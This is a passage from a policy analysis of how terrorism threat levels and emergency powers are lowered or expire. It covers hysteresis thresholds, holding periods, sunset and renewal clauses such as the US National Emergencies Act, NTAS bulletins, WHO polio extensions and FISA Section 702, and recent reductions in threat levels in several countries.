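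Another series would give different totals, but the gap and the hold have similar effects because both protect against a chance dip. If reports arrive at random and still average 20 a month, the chance of fewer than 15 in any one month is about 10%. The chance of three months in a row below 20 is also about 10%, because each month has a 47% chance and 0.47³ is about 0.10. If the rule combines the two and requires three months in a row below 15, chance alone would satisfy it only about once in 900 tries. A moderate gap therefore gives as much protection as a three-month hold but takes only one month.

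A wide gap between the thresholds can keep the level from coming down even in quiet periods. The operator has to know how many reports arrive in an ordinary month before choosing the lower threshold. If reports average 10 a month in quiet periods, the combined rule takes about three and a half months on average to lower the level. At 14 a month it takes ten months, and at 16 it takes two and a half years, although nothing is wrong. A drafter who has figures from a past quiet period should run them through the proposed rule to see whether the level would ever have come down.

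Hold times should reflect how long the danger can stay hidden. Three days may be long enough for a volcano whose activity is falling on every instrument, but it is too short for a group that plans attacks over several months. When the only indicator is the absence of attacks, the waiting-time formula from earlier gives the hold time.

Drafters should also say what interrupts the hold. In the example, the 16 reports in October of the first year restarted the hold and delayed the reduction from November to January, even though 16 would never have raised the level. A softer rule would require three of the last four months to be below 15, or the three-month average to be below 15. The average rule would have lowered the level in November, since September to November averaged 14.3.

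### One step or several

When a level is high for several reasons, those reasons can end one at a time, which favours lowering the level one step at a time. Each step also removes only some of the measures, so a mistake does less harm. Under the common Texas clause, ending one stage puts the next lower stage into effect.

Under NEI's approach, by contrast, plant staff choose the class that matches the remaining conditions, so they can go from a Site Area Emergency straight to an Unusual Event. This suits dangers that end abruptly. If police arrest everyone in a plot that was the only reason for a two-step raise, a rule that allows only one step down at a time forces the agency to publish a level it believes is too high.

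The time it takes to stand down depends on whether the holding periods run consecutively or concurrently. On a five-level ladder with a three-month hold at each step, going from the top to the bottom takes at least a year if the holds run consecutively. If they run concurrently, it takes three months, because the same quiet quarter can satisfy the criteria for every level. A good compromise is to run the holds concurrently, lower the alert to whatever level the current evidence supports, and let the official stop at an intermediate level only for a stated reason.

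In NEI's 2012 table, nuclear plants leave a General Emergency by ending the emergency and entering recovery, a separate state with its own work, rather than by stepping down to a lower level. Other systems could use a similar state. After a long period at Severe, an organisation may need a few weeks to rewrite rosters, return borrowed staff and hold postponed training. It could call those weeks recovery instead of staying at Severe, which would imply that an attack is still highly likely.

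### Who has to prove what

The burden usually falls on whoever wants to lower the level. Under NEI's guidance, an emergency director who expects a condition to outlast its time limit should declare the emergency at once. If a radioactive release is under way and nobody knows when it began, the director assumes it has already exceeded the time limit. The level can come down only after the condition has ended, and even then the plant "may" move to a lower class but does not have to. Operators have 15 minutes to declare an emergency, but the section on downgrading sets no deadline.

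For a reactor this is reasonable, because a release can harm people within hours and most emergencies are short. NEI also acknowledges the opposite risk, giving the example of harm that people may suffer during an evacuation. The longer an alert is likely to last, the weaker the case for always resolving doubt in favor of the higher level.

Demanding proof of safety is especially awkward in counter-terrorism because nobody can show that there is no plot. The alternative is to ask those who want to keep the level for evidence as strong as that needed to raise it. JTAC would have failed that test in the winter of 2004–05, when it kept the level up because attack planning "might" be going on. Under that test, the level would have come down several months sooner, but this would not have helped detect the July 2005 bombers.

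A middle course is to give each side the burden of proof in turn. Whoever wants to lower the level first has to show that the indicator met its threshold for the whole holding period. After that, whoever wants to keep the level up has to produce evidence. For the transport operator, the complete criterion might read as follows.

> The operations director lowers the response level from High to Normal within five working days of the third consecutive month with fewer than 15 credible reports. A month counts only if at least 90% of sites sent in their figures. If two months in a row fall short of 90%, the director decides on the other evidence available and records the reasons. The director may keep the level at High only by recording evidence received during those three months that would have justified raising it.

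The third sentence stops missing data from keeping the level up indefinitely. The last sentence is a deliberately narrow affirmative override, because a phrase like "exceptional circumstances" would let the director keep the level at High for any reason. The rule uses "lowers" because "may lower" would leave the director free to do nothing.

### Why intelligence agencies can't publish the same rules

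Terrorists can read a stand-down rule and change their plans, whereas a reservoir's level is public and doesn't depend on what the water supplier has announced. If an agency announced that it would lower the level after six months without a plot, a group could stay quiet for six months and attack when the guards had gone. Publishing the indicator could also do harm, because a group could use a count of known plots to help judge whether the agency had found it.

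Explicit criteria are still possible when the threat is deliberate, and nuclear plants have them for armed attacks. Under NEI's 2012 guidance, a hostile action in the outer area that the owner controls is an Alert, one inside the protected area is a Site Area Emergency, and one that takes physical control of the facility is a General Emergency. Guards can see where the attackers are, but an agency judging whether unknown people will attack in the next six months has nothing comparable to observe.

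Measuring the threat is probably a more serious problem than the risk that published criteria would help terrorists. Where many small groups and individuals act separately, one group that waits for the alert to be lowered has little influence on a national total, though it would have more where a single organisation carries out most of the attacks. Even a secret rule has to be based on some measure, and the numbers of plots, investigations and intercepted messages an agency records all depend on where it looks.

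Volcanologists have a similar problem, even with their instruments. In *Rational volcanic hazard forecasts and the use of volcanic alert levels*, Papale argues that alert levels imply an ability to predict eruptions that scientists' knowledge of a volcano doesn't support. A threshold of exactly 15 reports can mislead in the same way, because it makes a decision consistent and easy to check but doesn't improve the forecast behind it.

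An agency could do much more than define each level publicly. When it raises the level, it could write the criteria for lowering it in a classified document and show them to a body such as the Intelligence and Security Committee, whose members could later compare them with the decision. It could also publish the form of the rule while keeping the numbers secret, for example by announcing that a reduction from Severe requires two consecutive reviews in which its indicators were below their thresholds. This would show Parliament that a criterion existed while revealing little to a plotter.

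### Lifting the measures one by one

JTAC kept the national level at Critical for three days in August 2006, after police broke up a plot to destroy airliners with liquid explosives. On the first day, the government banned almost all hand luggage. Within days, it allowed passengers one small bag without liquids, and in November it let them carry liquids again in containers of up to 100 ml, under new European rules. The 100 ml limit then remained for most of the next two decades.

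The 100 ml limit on liquids is not a clear case of a ratchet, because it addressed a weakness in screening that had nothing to do with the alert. The police had arrested the plotters, but other people could still try the same method, and airport scanners could not reliably tell an explosive from a bottle of water. The natural criterion for lifting the limit was a machine that could detect liquid explosives inside a bag.

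Such machines did eventually end the limit in some places. The European Commission had planned to lift the restrictions in April 2013 but postponed the change. Several regional airports in Britain had dropped the limit by June 2024, when the government made them bring it back while it improved the new screening systems. Edinburgh and Birmingham began accepting containers of up to two litres in July 2025, and Heathrow followed in January 2026. Airports without approved scanners still apply the old limit, so the rule can differ between a traveller's outbound and return flights.

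Of the measures in force on 10 August 2006, the ban on nearly all hand luggage was an emergency response, and the government relaxed it within days. The limit on liquids needed its own condition for being lifted, because lowering the threat level could not remove the reason for it. An organisation that ties every measure to the threat level will lift some too early, but if it ties none to the level, it will have no occasion to lift any.

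The organisation should therefore start by listing the measures it has in place. For each one, it should record when the measure began, which method of attack it is meant to stop, what it costs, and whether the reason for it disappears when the alert level falls. The list should include measures that people no longer think of as security, such as a side door locked years ago.

Next, the organisation can apply the earlier cost rule to each measure instead of to the whole package. In an invented example, a concert venue's expected loss from an attack, without any of the measures, is £200,000 a month at High and £80,000 at Normal.

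| Measure | Monthly cost | Share of loss prevented | Saving at High | Saving at Normal | Time to restore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle barriers | £1,000 | 10% | £20,000 | £8,000 | Two months |
| Bag searches | £20,000 | 30% | £60,000 | £24,000 | One week |
| Extra patrols | £30,000 | 25% | £50,000 | £20,000 | Two days |
| Locked side entrance | £12,000 | 4% | £8,000 | £3,200 | Minutes |

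The entrance is not worth keeping locked at either level, so the venue should open it without waiting for the level to fall. The patrols are worth paying for only at High and should end when the level falls. The barriers are worth keeping at both levels, so the venue should make them a permanent part of the building.

Bag searches are the hardest measure to decide on. At Normal, they save £4,000 a month more than they cost if they prevent 30% of the loss, but they only break even if they prevent 25%, and nobody knows the true share to within five percentage points. The venue might therefore reasonably consider factors the table leaves out, such as how long people queue in the street, where they are themselves a target.

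The shares in the table are also valid only if the measures work separately. If patrols and bag searches would stop some of the same attacks, ending the patrols makes the searches more valuable. The venue should therefore lift one measure at a time, starting with the one that saves least for its cost, and recalculate before lifting the next.

The length of the wait between stages is a separate decision. A single venue can infer almost nothing from a month without an attack, because the month would very probably have been quiet anyway. But it can use that time to check whether the remaining measures still work. After ending the patrols, it could send in a tester with a prohibited item, check whether staff still report an unattended bag, and see whether the remaining guards are coping. Two or three weeks may be enough for that, and a longer wait needs some other justification.

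The last column of the table matters when deciding which measures to lift. The venue risks little by opening the side entrance, because it can lock it again in minutes. Removing the barriers is riskier, because restoring them takes two months and an attack could come before then. If two measures are about equally worthwhile, it makes sense to lift the one that is quicker to restore.

An organisation can also pay to make it faster to restore measures. It might keep the barriers in a nearby store, hold a contract for guards at two days' notice, or train ordinary staff to search bags. The roughly 1,500 military personnel on standby for Operation Temperer are a large reserve of this kind. These arrangements also cost money and should be listed in the inventory, or nobody will review them.

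Finally, the plan should state the condition for bringing each measure back. For the venue's patrols, this could be a rise to High or a credible report about the venue itself. Managers who can restore patrols on their own authority have less reason to keep them running just in case, and they can respond to a local danger without waiting for the national threat level to change.

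## Expiry dates, automatic defaults and forced reviews

A stand-down criterion has no effect until somebody applies it. In 2009 an American task force proposed a rule that would lower the alert level automatically.

Janet Napolitano, then secretary of homeland security, gave a group 60 days to review the colour-coded terrorism scale. Its chairs were William Webster, who had run both the FBI and the CIA, and Fran Townsend, formerly President Bush's homeland security adviser. They reported that the level "more easily moves up than comes down", according to the summary in Security Debrief's *Six Major Themes*, and called this a central weakness. Because the department found it institutionally hard to lower a level, they suggested a "forcing mechanism" that would return a raised level to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up.

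Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* reported that the task force wanted to cut the scale from five colours to three levels and make guarded, then the second-lowest, the lowest. This would have ended the long stay at yellow partly by renaming that level. It would also have formally ruled out any level below guarded, since the members thought the country would always have to be on guard.

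The 15-day period was less settled than it looks. The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009) records Townsend saying that members had discussed whether the level should fall automatically or only on set triggers. Harold Schaitberger, who led the firefighters' union, asked how quickly the level would return to guarded and how that would be determined. Webster replied that "the burden is on those that want to keep it", but gave no number of days. The council then approved the report unanimously.

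A 15-day rule would have changed little for most of the alerts the department had declared. The five national orange alerts lasted between 10 and 30 days, so the secretary would have had to renew only three of them, once each. The 2004 alert for financial firms would have needed six renewals. The aviation alert, which stayed at orange for more than 1,500 days, would have needed about a hundred, each supported by credible intelligence of a continuing threat. The department would either have run out of such intelligence and lowered the level, or have started renewing the alert with the same statement every two weeks.

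### Who has to act

Under the colour system, the threat level stayed where it was unless the secretary changed it, whereas the proposal would let it fall unless someone signed to keep it high.

Automatic expiry matters because blame makes officials reluctant to lower a level. The official in the earlier example would raise the level at a 40% chance of attack but lower it only below 20%, so it stayed up when the chance fell to 22%. If the level expires automatically, the official has to decide whether to impose it again, which requires a 40% chance. At 22%, the official doesn't reimpose it, and the level falls.

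The argument fails if people treat a lapse like any other reduction. An official who expects an inquiry to ask why they let the level expire will go back to using the 20% threshold, and so will renew at 22%. An expiry clause therefore protects an official more if the organisation announces it when raising the level, so that everyone knows the level will end unless new evidence arrives.

A default also takes effect only when the official would rather not act. If renewing takes a minute and requires no reasons, an official with even a mild preference for caution will renew, and the level will stay up as it would have without the expiry clause.

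### Alerts that end and bulletins that come back

The National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS), which replaced the colours in April 2011, went further than the task force by having no permanent level. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would issue an alert about a specific, credible threat, and the alert would expire automatically on a set date unless new information justified extending it. DHS chose the period for each alert, so there was no general 15-day limit.

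DHS issued no alerts in the system's first four years. In December 2015 it added bulletins, which cover what DHS's *NTAS Frequently Asked Questions* calls "current developments or general trends". Like an alert, a bulletin has an expiry date, but it doesn't require a specific threat, and a general trend rarely ends on a particular day.

By May 2018 DHS had reissued its first bulletin six times, for a total of seven in 29 months, according to CalHospitalPrepare's *Reissue of the National Terrorism Advisory System (NTAS) Bulletin* (2018). A second run began in January 2021. The June 2022 bulletin was the sixth of that run, according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert* (2022). The seventh replaced it when it was about to expire, according to Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence*. An eighth followed in May 2023.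 Apart from a gap of about two weeks in the spring of 2021, the second run kept the country under a terrorism bulletin for nearly three years. Both Security Magazine headlines called the bulletins alerts, so even the trade press was not observing the distinction between bulletins and alerts that was supposed to keep alerts rare.

The run ended when the eighth bulletin expired on 24 November 2023, and DHS issued no other until 22 June 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025). During that 576-day gap, on New Year's Day 2025, a man drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people, so the absence of a bulletin was not a reliable sign of calm.

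DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) set the Iran warning to expire on 22 September 2025. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, no bulletin was in force. In HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article published the next day, the former intelligence official Charles Sowell complained that DHS had still not issued one. According to a notice on the NTAS website, there had been no updates since 17 February because federal funding had lapsed.

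The position in late 2026 is less certain. ABC30's *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) described a September warning that foreign terrorist groups were still encouraging attacks. ABC News had reviewed the document, but the report didn't identify it as an NTAS bulletin.

NTAS solved the problem of warnings that never end, at least after 2023. But now a reader who finds no current bulletin can't tell whether DHS has judged the danger to be low, has not got round to writing one, or has no staff at work.

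### Renewal by signature

American national emergencies have had an expiry rule for much longer. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency ends on its anniversary unless the president publishes a notice of continuation and sends it to Congress within the preceding 90 days.

President Carter declared an emergency over Iran on 14 November 1979, ten days after militants seized the American embassy in Tehran. Presidents have since continued it 47 times to keep it from expiring. The latest notice, The White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Iran* (2026), gives the reason that relations with Iran "have not yet normalized" and that the agreements of January 1981 are still being implemented. President Biden's notice, in the Federal Register's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2024), gave the same reason in the same words. Trump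 (2026) separately continued a second Iran emergency, dating from 1995, in March.

Iran is one of many such cases. Presidents continued at least 44 declared national emergencies in the year to 24 June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026), which lists the status of each declaration. The center is a legal institute that wants tighter limits on emergency powers.

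The list also shows how emergencies end. Of its first 89 entries, 44 are those recent continuations. Presidents or Congress deliberately ended another 33, in some cases replacing them with a new emergency. Only five appear to have expired, including the 2009 swine flu emergency and an order on Russian uranium that a newer emergency had already replaced. The other seven show neither a renewal nor an end, mostly because they were declared in 2025. The expiry rule seems to have cleared away a few declarations that nobody needed, while nearly all the endings that mattered took a decision, as they would have without the rule.

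The Act also requires each house to meet every six months to consider a vote on ending each emergency, but neither house held such a vote until 2019. An emergency does not end if Congress skips the meeting. Congress could originally end one by a resolution of both houses, but after a Supreme Court decision in 1983 it had to make the resolution subject to a presidential veto. Since then, the president has been able to continue an emergency alone, while Congress has in practice needed a two-thirds vote in both houses to end one against the president's wishes.

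### Renewal by committee and by vote

Adding people to the decision does not always help lower an alert. The World Health Organization (WHO) declared the international spread of polio an emergency in May 2014. Its emergency recommendations to governments expire after three months unless the director-general extends them after hearing from a committee of outside experts. By March 2025 the polio committee had met 41 times, about once every three months, and the emergency was still in force.

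These renewals had more evidence behind them than the Iran notices. The committee reviewed new reports from affected countries each time, and polio was still spreading. The same three-month rule applied to the Zika emergency, which WHO ended in 2016 after nine months, and to the COVID-19 emergency, which it ended after a little more than three years. A long series of renewals therefore does not prove that the reviews were a formality, because the danger may have lasted.

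But the polio case shows how weak a time limit can be. WHO's rules forbid temporary recommendations to continue beyond the second annual World Health Assembly after the declaration. On a plain reading, the polio recommendations reached that limit in May 2015. WHO has kept extending them for a decade since, and no court or outside authority has the job of stopping it.

In Britain, Parliament had to vote to renew temporary counter-terrorism powers. It passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act's powers lasted six months unless both Houses approved an order renewing them. A replacement Act in 1976 lengthened the period to a year. Another, in 1984, kept the yearly votes and added a five-year limit, after which the government would need a new Act. Its 1989 replacement kept the yearly votes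 but dropped the five-year limit. By the time Parliament passed the permanent Terrorism Act in 2000 to replace them, the temporary measures had lasted 26 years.

Members of Parliament could accept or reject a renewal order but not amend it. A member who opposed one power had to either accept it or vote against all the others too, in the middle of a bombing campaign. Ministers could leave individual powers out of the renewal, and in 1998 they left out the power to issue exclusion orders, which banned suspects from part or all of the United Kingdom. Yearly renewal therefore made it easy for the government to drop a power it no longer wanted, but gave Parliament little control over powers the government wanted to keep.

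### When a sunset takes effect

The clearest lapses are in American surveillance law, where renewal requires a new Act. Congress renewed three surveillance provisions several times, then let them expire on 15 March 2020. Two were from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and covered business records and wiretaps that follow a suspect between devices. The third, from 2004, covered suspected terrorists with no known link to a foreign group. Both houses voted for an extension, but in different versions, and the House dropped the bill after President Trump threatened to veto it. Five years later, Congress had still not revived the three provisions.

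A larger power, Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, was repealed automatically on 12 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026). It had let intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a separate court order for each target. In *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension* (2026), the privacy group EPIC blamed Republican leaders for refusing to let the House vote on reforms.

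In both cases, the default took effect because members of Congress disagreed about privacy and procedure, not because Congress had decided that the danger had passed. This is a reason to be cautious about copying such clauses into a threat-level system, where the level is supposed to follow the evidence.

Supporters of Section 702 then looked for an easier way to renew it. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026) reported that three senior officials, including the director of national intelligence, asked Congress in November 2026 to restore the law. One plan was to attach it to the yearly defence bill, which Congress has to pass anyway. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) pointed out that the incoming Democratic majority would probably reform the programme. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before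 New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) named two senior Democrats, Jim Himes and Mark Warner, who wanted to act before that majority arrived. Both articles are hostile to the plan, which was still unsettled on 18 November, but they identify a real weakness of expiry dates, which is that whoever schedules the renewal vote can choose which legislators take part in it.

### What makes an expiry clause work

| Measure | Who must act to renew it | What renewal takes | Limit on renewals | Result |
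| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US national emergency | The president | A published notice | None | At least 44 continued in a year |
| NTAS bulletin | DHS | A new bulletin | None | Two long runs, then gaps |
| WHO polio recommendations | Director-general, after expert advice | A committee meeting | Passed in 2015 | Still renewed in 2025 |
| British temporary Acts | Ministers and both Houses | A vote without amendments | Five years, in one Act only | Made permanent in 2000 |
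| PATRIOT Act provisions | Congress and the president | A new Act | None | Lapsed in 2020 |
| Section 702 | Congress and the president | A new Act | None | Lapsed in 2026 |

Legal scholars have studied expiry dates mostly in legislation. Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) compares permanent laws, which are hard to pass but easy to keep, with temporary ones, which supporters must defend again at every renewal. Gersen thinks temporary laws suit new risks in particular, because legislators can act quickly and decide again when they know more. John Ip's *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013) considers expiry dates in laws passed soon after attacks, which are meant to allow a calmer debate later. Antonios Kouroutakis's *The Constitutional Value of Sunset Clauses* (2017) traces the use of these clauses through British history and values them as a way for Parliament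 to keep some control over the executive.

All three arguments depend on the second decision being a genuine one. The table suggests that this is unlikely when the person who uses a power can renew it alone. It can happen, since DHS did eventually stop issuing bulletins, but a drafter shouldn't rely on it. Requiring a new law makes renewal much harder, but the power may then lapse for reasons unrelated to the danger. For a response level, a sensible middle option is to require the agreement of a second person who has no stake in the measures.

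The evidence required for a renewal matters at least as much as the number of people who must sign it. The National Emergencies Act does not require evidence of anything that has happened since the last renewal, so a president can cite the 1981 agreements with Iran in 2027 just as well as in 2024. A threat-level rule can require new evidence each time, such as the country reports that the WHO committee uses at every renewal.

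Renewals should also be frequent enough to catch a change, but not so frequent that they become a form to fill in. A rough calculation helps here. Suppose each renewal costs £5,000 in staff time, an unnecessary day at the high level costs £2,000, and the danger will last about 200 days. If the level expires every T days, and ends only on those dates, there will be about 200/T renewals, and the level will outlast the danger by T/2 days on average. The total cost is

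£5,000 × 200/T + £2,000 × T/2,

which is lowest when T = √(2 × 5,000 × 200/2,000), or about 32 days. At that interval the total is about £63,000. It would be £82,000 with a 15-day expiry and £186,000 with a 180-day one. (This assumes that each review notices when the danger has ended. A review that always renews makes every interval a waste of money.)

Caps on renewals have proved weaker than they sound. Parliament responded to the five-year limit in the 1984 Act by passing another Act without one, and WHO continued past its own limit. A cap works better if it changes who decides. After two renewals, for example, the decision could move to someone more senior or to an outside reviewer. The level could still stay high for as long as the danger lasted, but the people who first raised it could not keep it there on their own.

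### Expiry for a British threat level

JTAC reviews British threat levels, but they have no expiry date, so a review that reaches no conclusion leaves the level where it was.

An expiry date would suit the six-month forecast issued with the Severe threat level in April 2026. That forecast ran out at the end of October. JTAC may well have made a new one since, but the public can't tell whether the forecast on display has been renewed.

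Under a hypothetical rule, Severe would lapse to Substantial after 180 days unless JTAC recorded new evidence for keeping it. Days at Critical would count toward the 180. The two short high spells since 2020 would have ended before the first expiry date. The three long ones would have needed 18 renewals, and the present spell would need one in late October 2026, making 19 written justifications in just over twenty years. The Northern Ireland level would have needed 23 during its eleven and a half years at Severe.

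The extra work would be small, because JTAC already carries out the reviews. Levels might not have come down any sooner. If JTAC had good evidence each time, only the record would have changed. But outsiders lack that record for the periods of high threat level that ended in 2009 and 2011, and the Intelligence and Security Committee could read the justifications even if the public couldn't.

The government could publish the date or, as with stand-down criteria, show it only to the committee. If the date were public, JTAC would have to explain a renewal when nothing visible had happened.

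### Lapsing by accident

The strongest objection to expiry is that a level might end because somebody forgot to renew it, fell ill or had no budget. The frozen NTAS website in February 2026 shows that this could happen. A level that needed a signature that week might have lapsed days before the strikes on Iran.

Even the date of expiry can be unclear. According to the Brennan Center, the 1995 Iran emergency "technically lapsed" for two months in 2018, because the president had continued it for one year on 13 January 2017 and did not do so again until 12 March 2018. That reading counts the year from the notice, but the Act counts it from the anniversary of the declaration, 15 March, so the second notice came three days before the emergency would have expired. The disagreement had no obvious consequences, but a drafter can avoid it by specifying the day from which the year runs.

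American surveillance law deals with accidental lapses by letting existing authorisations continue. The surveillance court had approved a year of Section 702 collection on 17 March 2026, according to the Brennan Center. When the law lapsed in June, the agencies therefore had about nine more months to collect under that approval. After that, they will generally need a court order for each target. When an earlier surveillance law expired in 2008, the court held that orders already given to companies remained in force, according to the Congressional Research Service.

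The transition period protects against a sudden gap, but it removes most of the pressure to act by the expiry date. The agencies' effective deadline is March 2027. They may be able to avoid that too, because in June two Senate committee chairs urged the administration to draft, "if necessary", an executive order to fill the gap. A long transition is reasonable for a programme that would take Congress months to restore.

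JTAC has usually raised the national threat level within a day of an attack or arrests, and it could restore a level that had lapsed by mistake just as fast. The harm from an accidental lapse depends mainly on what site operators do during that day, and few will have removed their vehicle barriers. Measures that take weeks to restore should therefore not end automatically when the level does. An organisation can let the level lapse on time but require a separate decision before anyone dismantles them.

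### Adding expiry to a stand-down rule

The transport operator in the earlier example already has a rule for lowering its response level after three consecutive months with fewer than 15 credible reports. An expiry clause would cover cases where nobody applies that rule.

> High ends 90 days after the operations director declares or renews it. The director may renew it for up to 90 days by recording the figures received since that date and showing that they do not meet the stand-down criterion. The head of internal audit must countersign every renewal after the second. If nobody with authority to decide is available on the expiry date, High continues for a single extension of seven days and then ends.

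The renewal test has to match the criterion for lowering the level. Requiring a month with 20 or more reports, the figure that raises the level, would remove the gap between the two thresholds. In the two invented years of reports, that stricter test would have cut the time at High from 17 months to 15, but it would also have lowered the level in August of the second year and raised it again in September.

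With the test as written, the clause changes nothing in either year as long as the director does the job. If the director stops checking the figures, High ends within 90 days instead of staying in force until somebody notices. The operator should send the director a reminder two weeks before each expiry date and count how often the seven-day extension is used. Using it more than once or twice in a few years would mean that nobody is reliably in charge of the level.

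## Taking and announcing a decision to lower

An expiry clause can force a decision, but someone still has to judge that the danger has fallen and tell the public. Between 2019 and 2025, officials in Northern Ireland, Australia, Sweden and the Netherlands lowered their terrorism levels a total of five times.

| Reduction | Who decided | Published reason | What the level did next |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
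| Netherlands, 9 Dec 2019, from 4 to 3 of 5 | NCTV, the counter-terrorism coordinator | Fewer attacks in Europe since the end of 2017 | Back to 4 in December 2023, still 4 in June 2026 |
| Northern Ireland, 22 Mar 2022, Severe to Substantial | MI5 | An unstated threshold | Severe again after 371 days |
| Australia, 28 Nov 2022, Probable to Possible | ASIO, the domestic intelligence agency | Fewer extremists intending to attack than in 2014 | Probable again after 616 days, still Probable in June 2026 |
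| Northern Ireland, 6 Mar 2024, Severe to Substantial | MI5 | None specific | Still Substantial in June 2026 |
| Sweden, 23 May 2025, from 4 to 3 of 5 | Head of the Security Service | Weaker Islamist threat since late 2023 | Still 3 in January 2026 |

In each case an agency or a senior official made the judgement, not an elected politician. Clare O'Neil, Australia's home affairs minister in 2022, said the government would accept such advice from ASIO "every day of the week". The agencies differed much more in how they explained their decisions.

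### The reasons they gave

MI5 disclosed the least. In *Northern Ireland-related Terrorism threat level lowered*, the government announced that the level had "met the threshold to lower". This implies that MI5 has a threshold, but the government did not explain what it measures or where it lies. Two years later, a statement to Parliament, recorded in Hansard as *Northern Ireland-related Terrorism Threat Level* (2024), called the process "systematic, comprehensive and rigorous" and credited the police and MI5, but did not identify anything that had changed.

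Published statistics don't reveal the reason either. Young, in *Terrorism-related threat in Northern Ireland lowered from severe to substantial*, reported that 2023 was the first year without a security-related death since police records began in 1969. But police statistics showed more paramilitary shootings, bombings and assaults that year. MI5 may have given more weight to the deaths, or it may have relied on intelligence that these statistics don't reflect.

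ASIO compared the situation with its reasons for raising the level in 2014. It found that those factors had gone or weakened, and in particular that fewer violent extremists intended to attack in Australia, according to the Australian Department of Home Affairs' press release *National terrorism threat level* (2022). At a press conference, whose transcript the department published under the same title, ASIO's head, Mike Burgess, said that a smaller caseload was part of the reason but would not give the numbers.

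O'Neil also gave figures that outsiders can check, counting 11 attacks and 21 major disruptions of attack planning since 2014. Half of the foiled plots came in the first two years, according to The Independent's *Australia downgrades threat level for terrorist attack for first time*. So the police and ASIO foiled about five plots a year at first and fewer than two a year afterwards.

Sweden's reasons for raising and lowering the level match even more closely. In August 2023, after protesters desecrated copies of the Qur'an, the Security Service judged that Sweden had gone from a "legitimate" to a "prioritised" target for Islamist extremists, according to the Swedish Ministry of Justice's *Swedish Security Service raises terror threat level* (2023). When the service lowered the level, its head of operations said that propaganda against Sweden had subsided and no longer singled the country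 out, according to Arab News' *Swedish intelligence lowers terror threat level* (2025).

The Swedish Security Service's *Decrease in the terrorist threat level from high to elevated* (2025) dates the decline in the Islamist threat from late 2023, about a year and a half before the agency lowered the level. The agency may have been waiting to see whether the decline would last, or the threat may have taken that long to fall far enough. Sweden has lowered the level faster before. The Government of Sweden's *Swedish Security Service lowers terrorist threat level* (2025) lists an earlier spell at 4 from November 2015 to March 2016. However, the level has not been below 3 since late 2010.

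The Dutch coordinator, the NCTV, publishes a full threat assessment twice a year, so its decisions are the easiest to examine. In *Threat level lowered to 3* (2019), it explained that Europe had suffered dozens of jihadist attacks a year from 2015 to 2017 but only sporadic ones since, and that the change seemed to be lasting.

Events in the Netherlands gave NCTV reason not to lower the level. A gunman had killed four people in Utrecht that March, and two weeks before the reduction, police arrested two men on suspicion of planning an attack with bomb vests and car bombs. NCTV's full assessment, *Dreigingsbeeld Terrorisme Nederland 51* (2019), described the number of incidents in 2018 and 2019 as unprecedented by Dutch standards. NCTV lowered the level anyway, reasoning that level 4 is for a more acute situation. It may have been right to give more weight to a trend based on dozens of European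 attacks than to a handful of Dutch incidents, but it did not explain why the European trend was the better guide to the risk of an attack in the Netherlands.

NCTV has also published its reasons for not lowering the level. *Dreigingsbeeld Terrorisme Nederland December 2025* (NCTV, 2025) reported fewer attacks in Europe over the previous six months and a jihadist threat that had "probably temporarily" diminished. NCTV kept the level at 4 because Islamic State could quickly rebuild its ability to attack if military operations against it eased, and because right-wing extremists, anti-government extremists and people acting alone still posed a threat.

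The two decisions suggest an unwritten holding period, since a two-year decline was enough for NCTV in 2019 but a six-month decline was not enough in 2025. They are also inconsistent. In 2019 NCTV counted the pressure of arrests and convictions on jihadists as a sign of improvement, but in 2025 it treated the effect of military pressure as a reason to wait. Treating every improvement that depends on continued effort as temporary would prevent the level from ever falling.

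Canada set its national threat level at Medium, the middle of five levels, in October 2014. It was still Medium in May 2021 and has apparently not changed since. Officials review the level at least every four months, so by 2021 they had reviewed it about twenty times without changing it. The wording of the levels may partly explain this. Medium means that an attack "could occur", while Low means that one is "possible but unlikely". An attack could occur in almost any year, so it is hard to imagine evidence that would rule out Medium.

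### What stayed in place

All four governments told people that precautions would continue. After the 2022 reduction in Northern Ireland, the chief constable said the public would not see an immediate change in policing. The chair of the Police Federation, which represents officers, saw "very little difference between the two levels" (Jacques, 2022, *Terrorism threat level in Northern Ireland reduced for first time*). In Sweden, a notice on the government's emergency information site told authorities and other organisations to keep taking appropriate security measures (Krisinformation.se, *Lowering of terror threat level*).

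O'Neil promised that a lower level would not mean a lower "operational tempo" for Australia's agencies. AUSTRAC, the country's financial crime regulator, similarly advised firms that report suspicious payments to it not to infer a lower risk of terrorism financing (*Australia's national terrorism threat level downgraded*). However, Burgess said in June 2026 that ASIO had put more resources into counter-terrorism when it raised the level in 2024, in a speech reprinted in *The changing Australian threat landscape* (Gunaratna, 2026).

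Dutch officials had a particular reason to promise continuity. When the Netherlands lowered its level in 2009 because al-Qaeda had weakened in Europe, the government also cut police and intelligence budgets. The terrorism researcher Jelle van Buuren later described this as a trauma (Leiden University, *Jelle van Buuren on NOS.nl about the reduced threat level for terrorism*, 2020). An agency that expects budget cuts when it lowers the level has a reason not to lower it. In 2019 the justice minister told parliament, in the letter that accompanied the new assessment, that the threat still called for undiminished effort (Grapperhaus, *Brief van de Minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2019).

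These promises of "no immediate change" are sensible on the first day, but any measure without its own review date can stay in place indefinitely.

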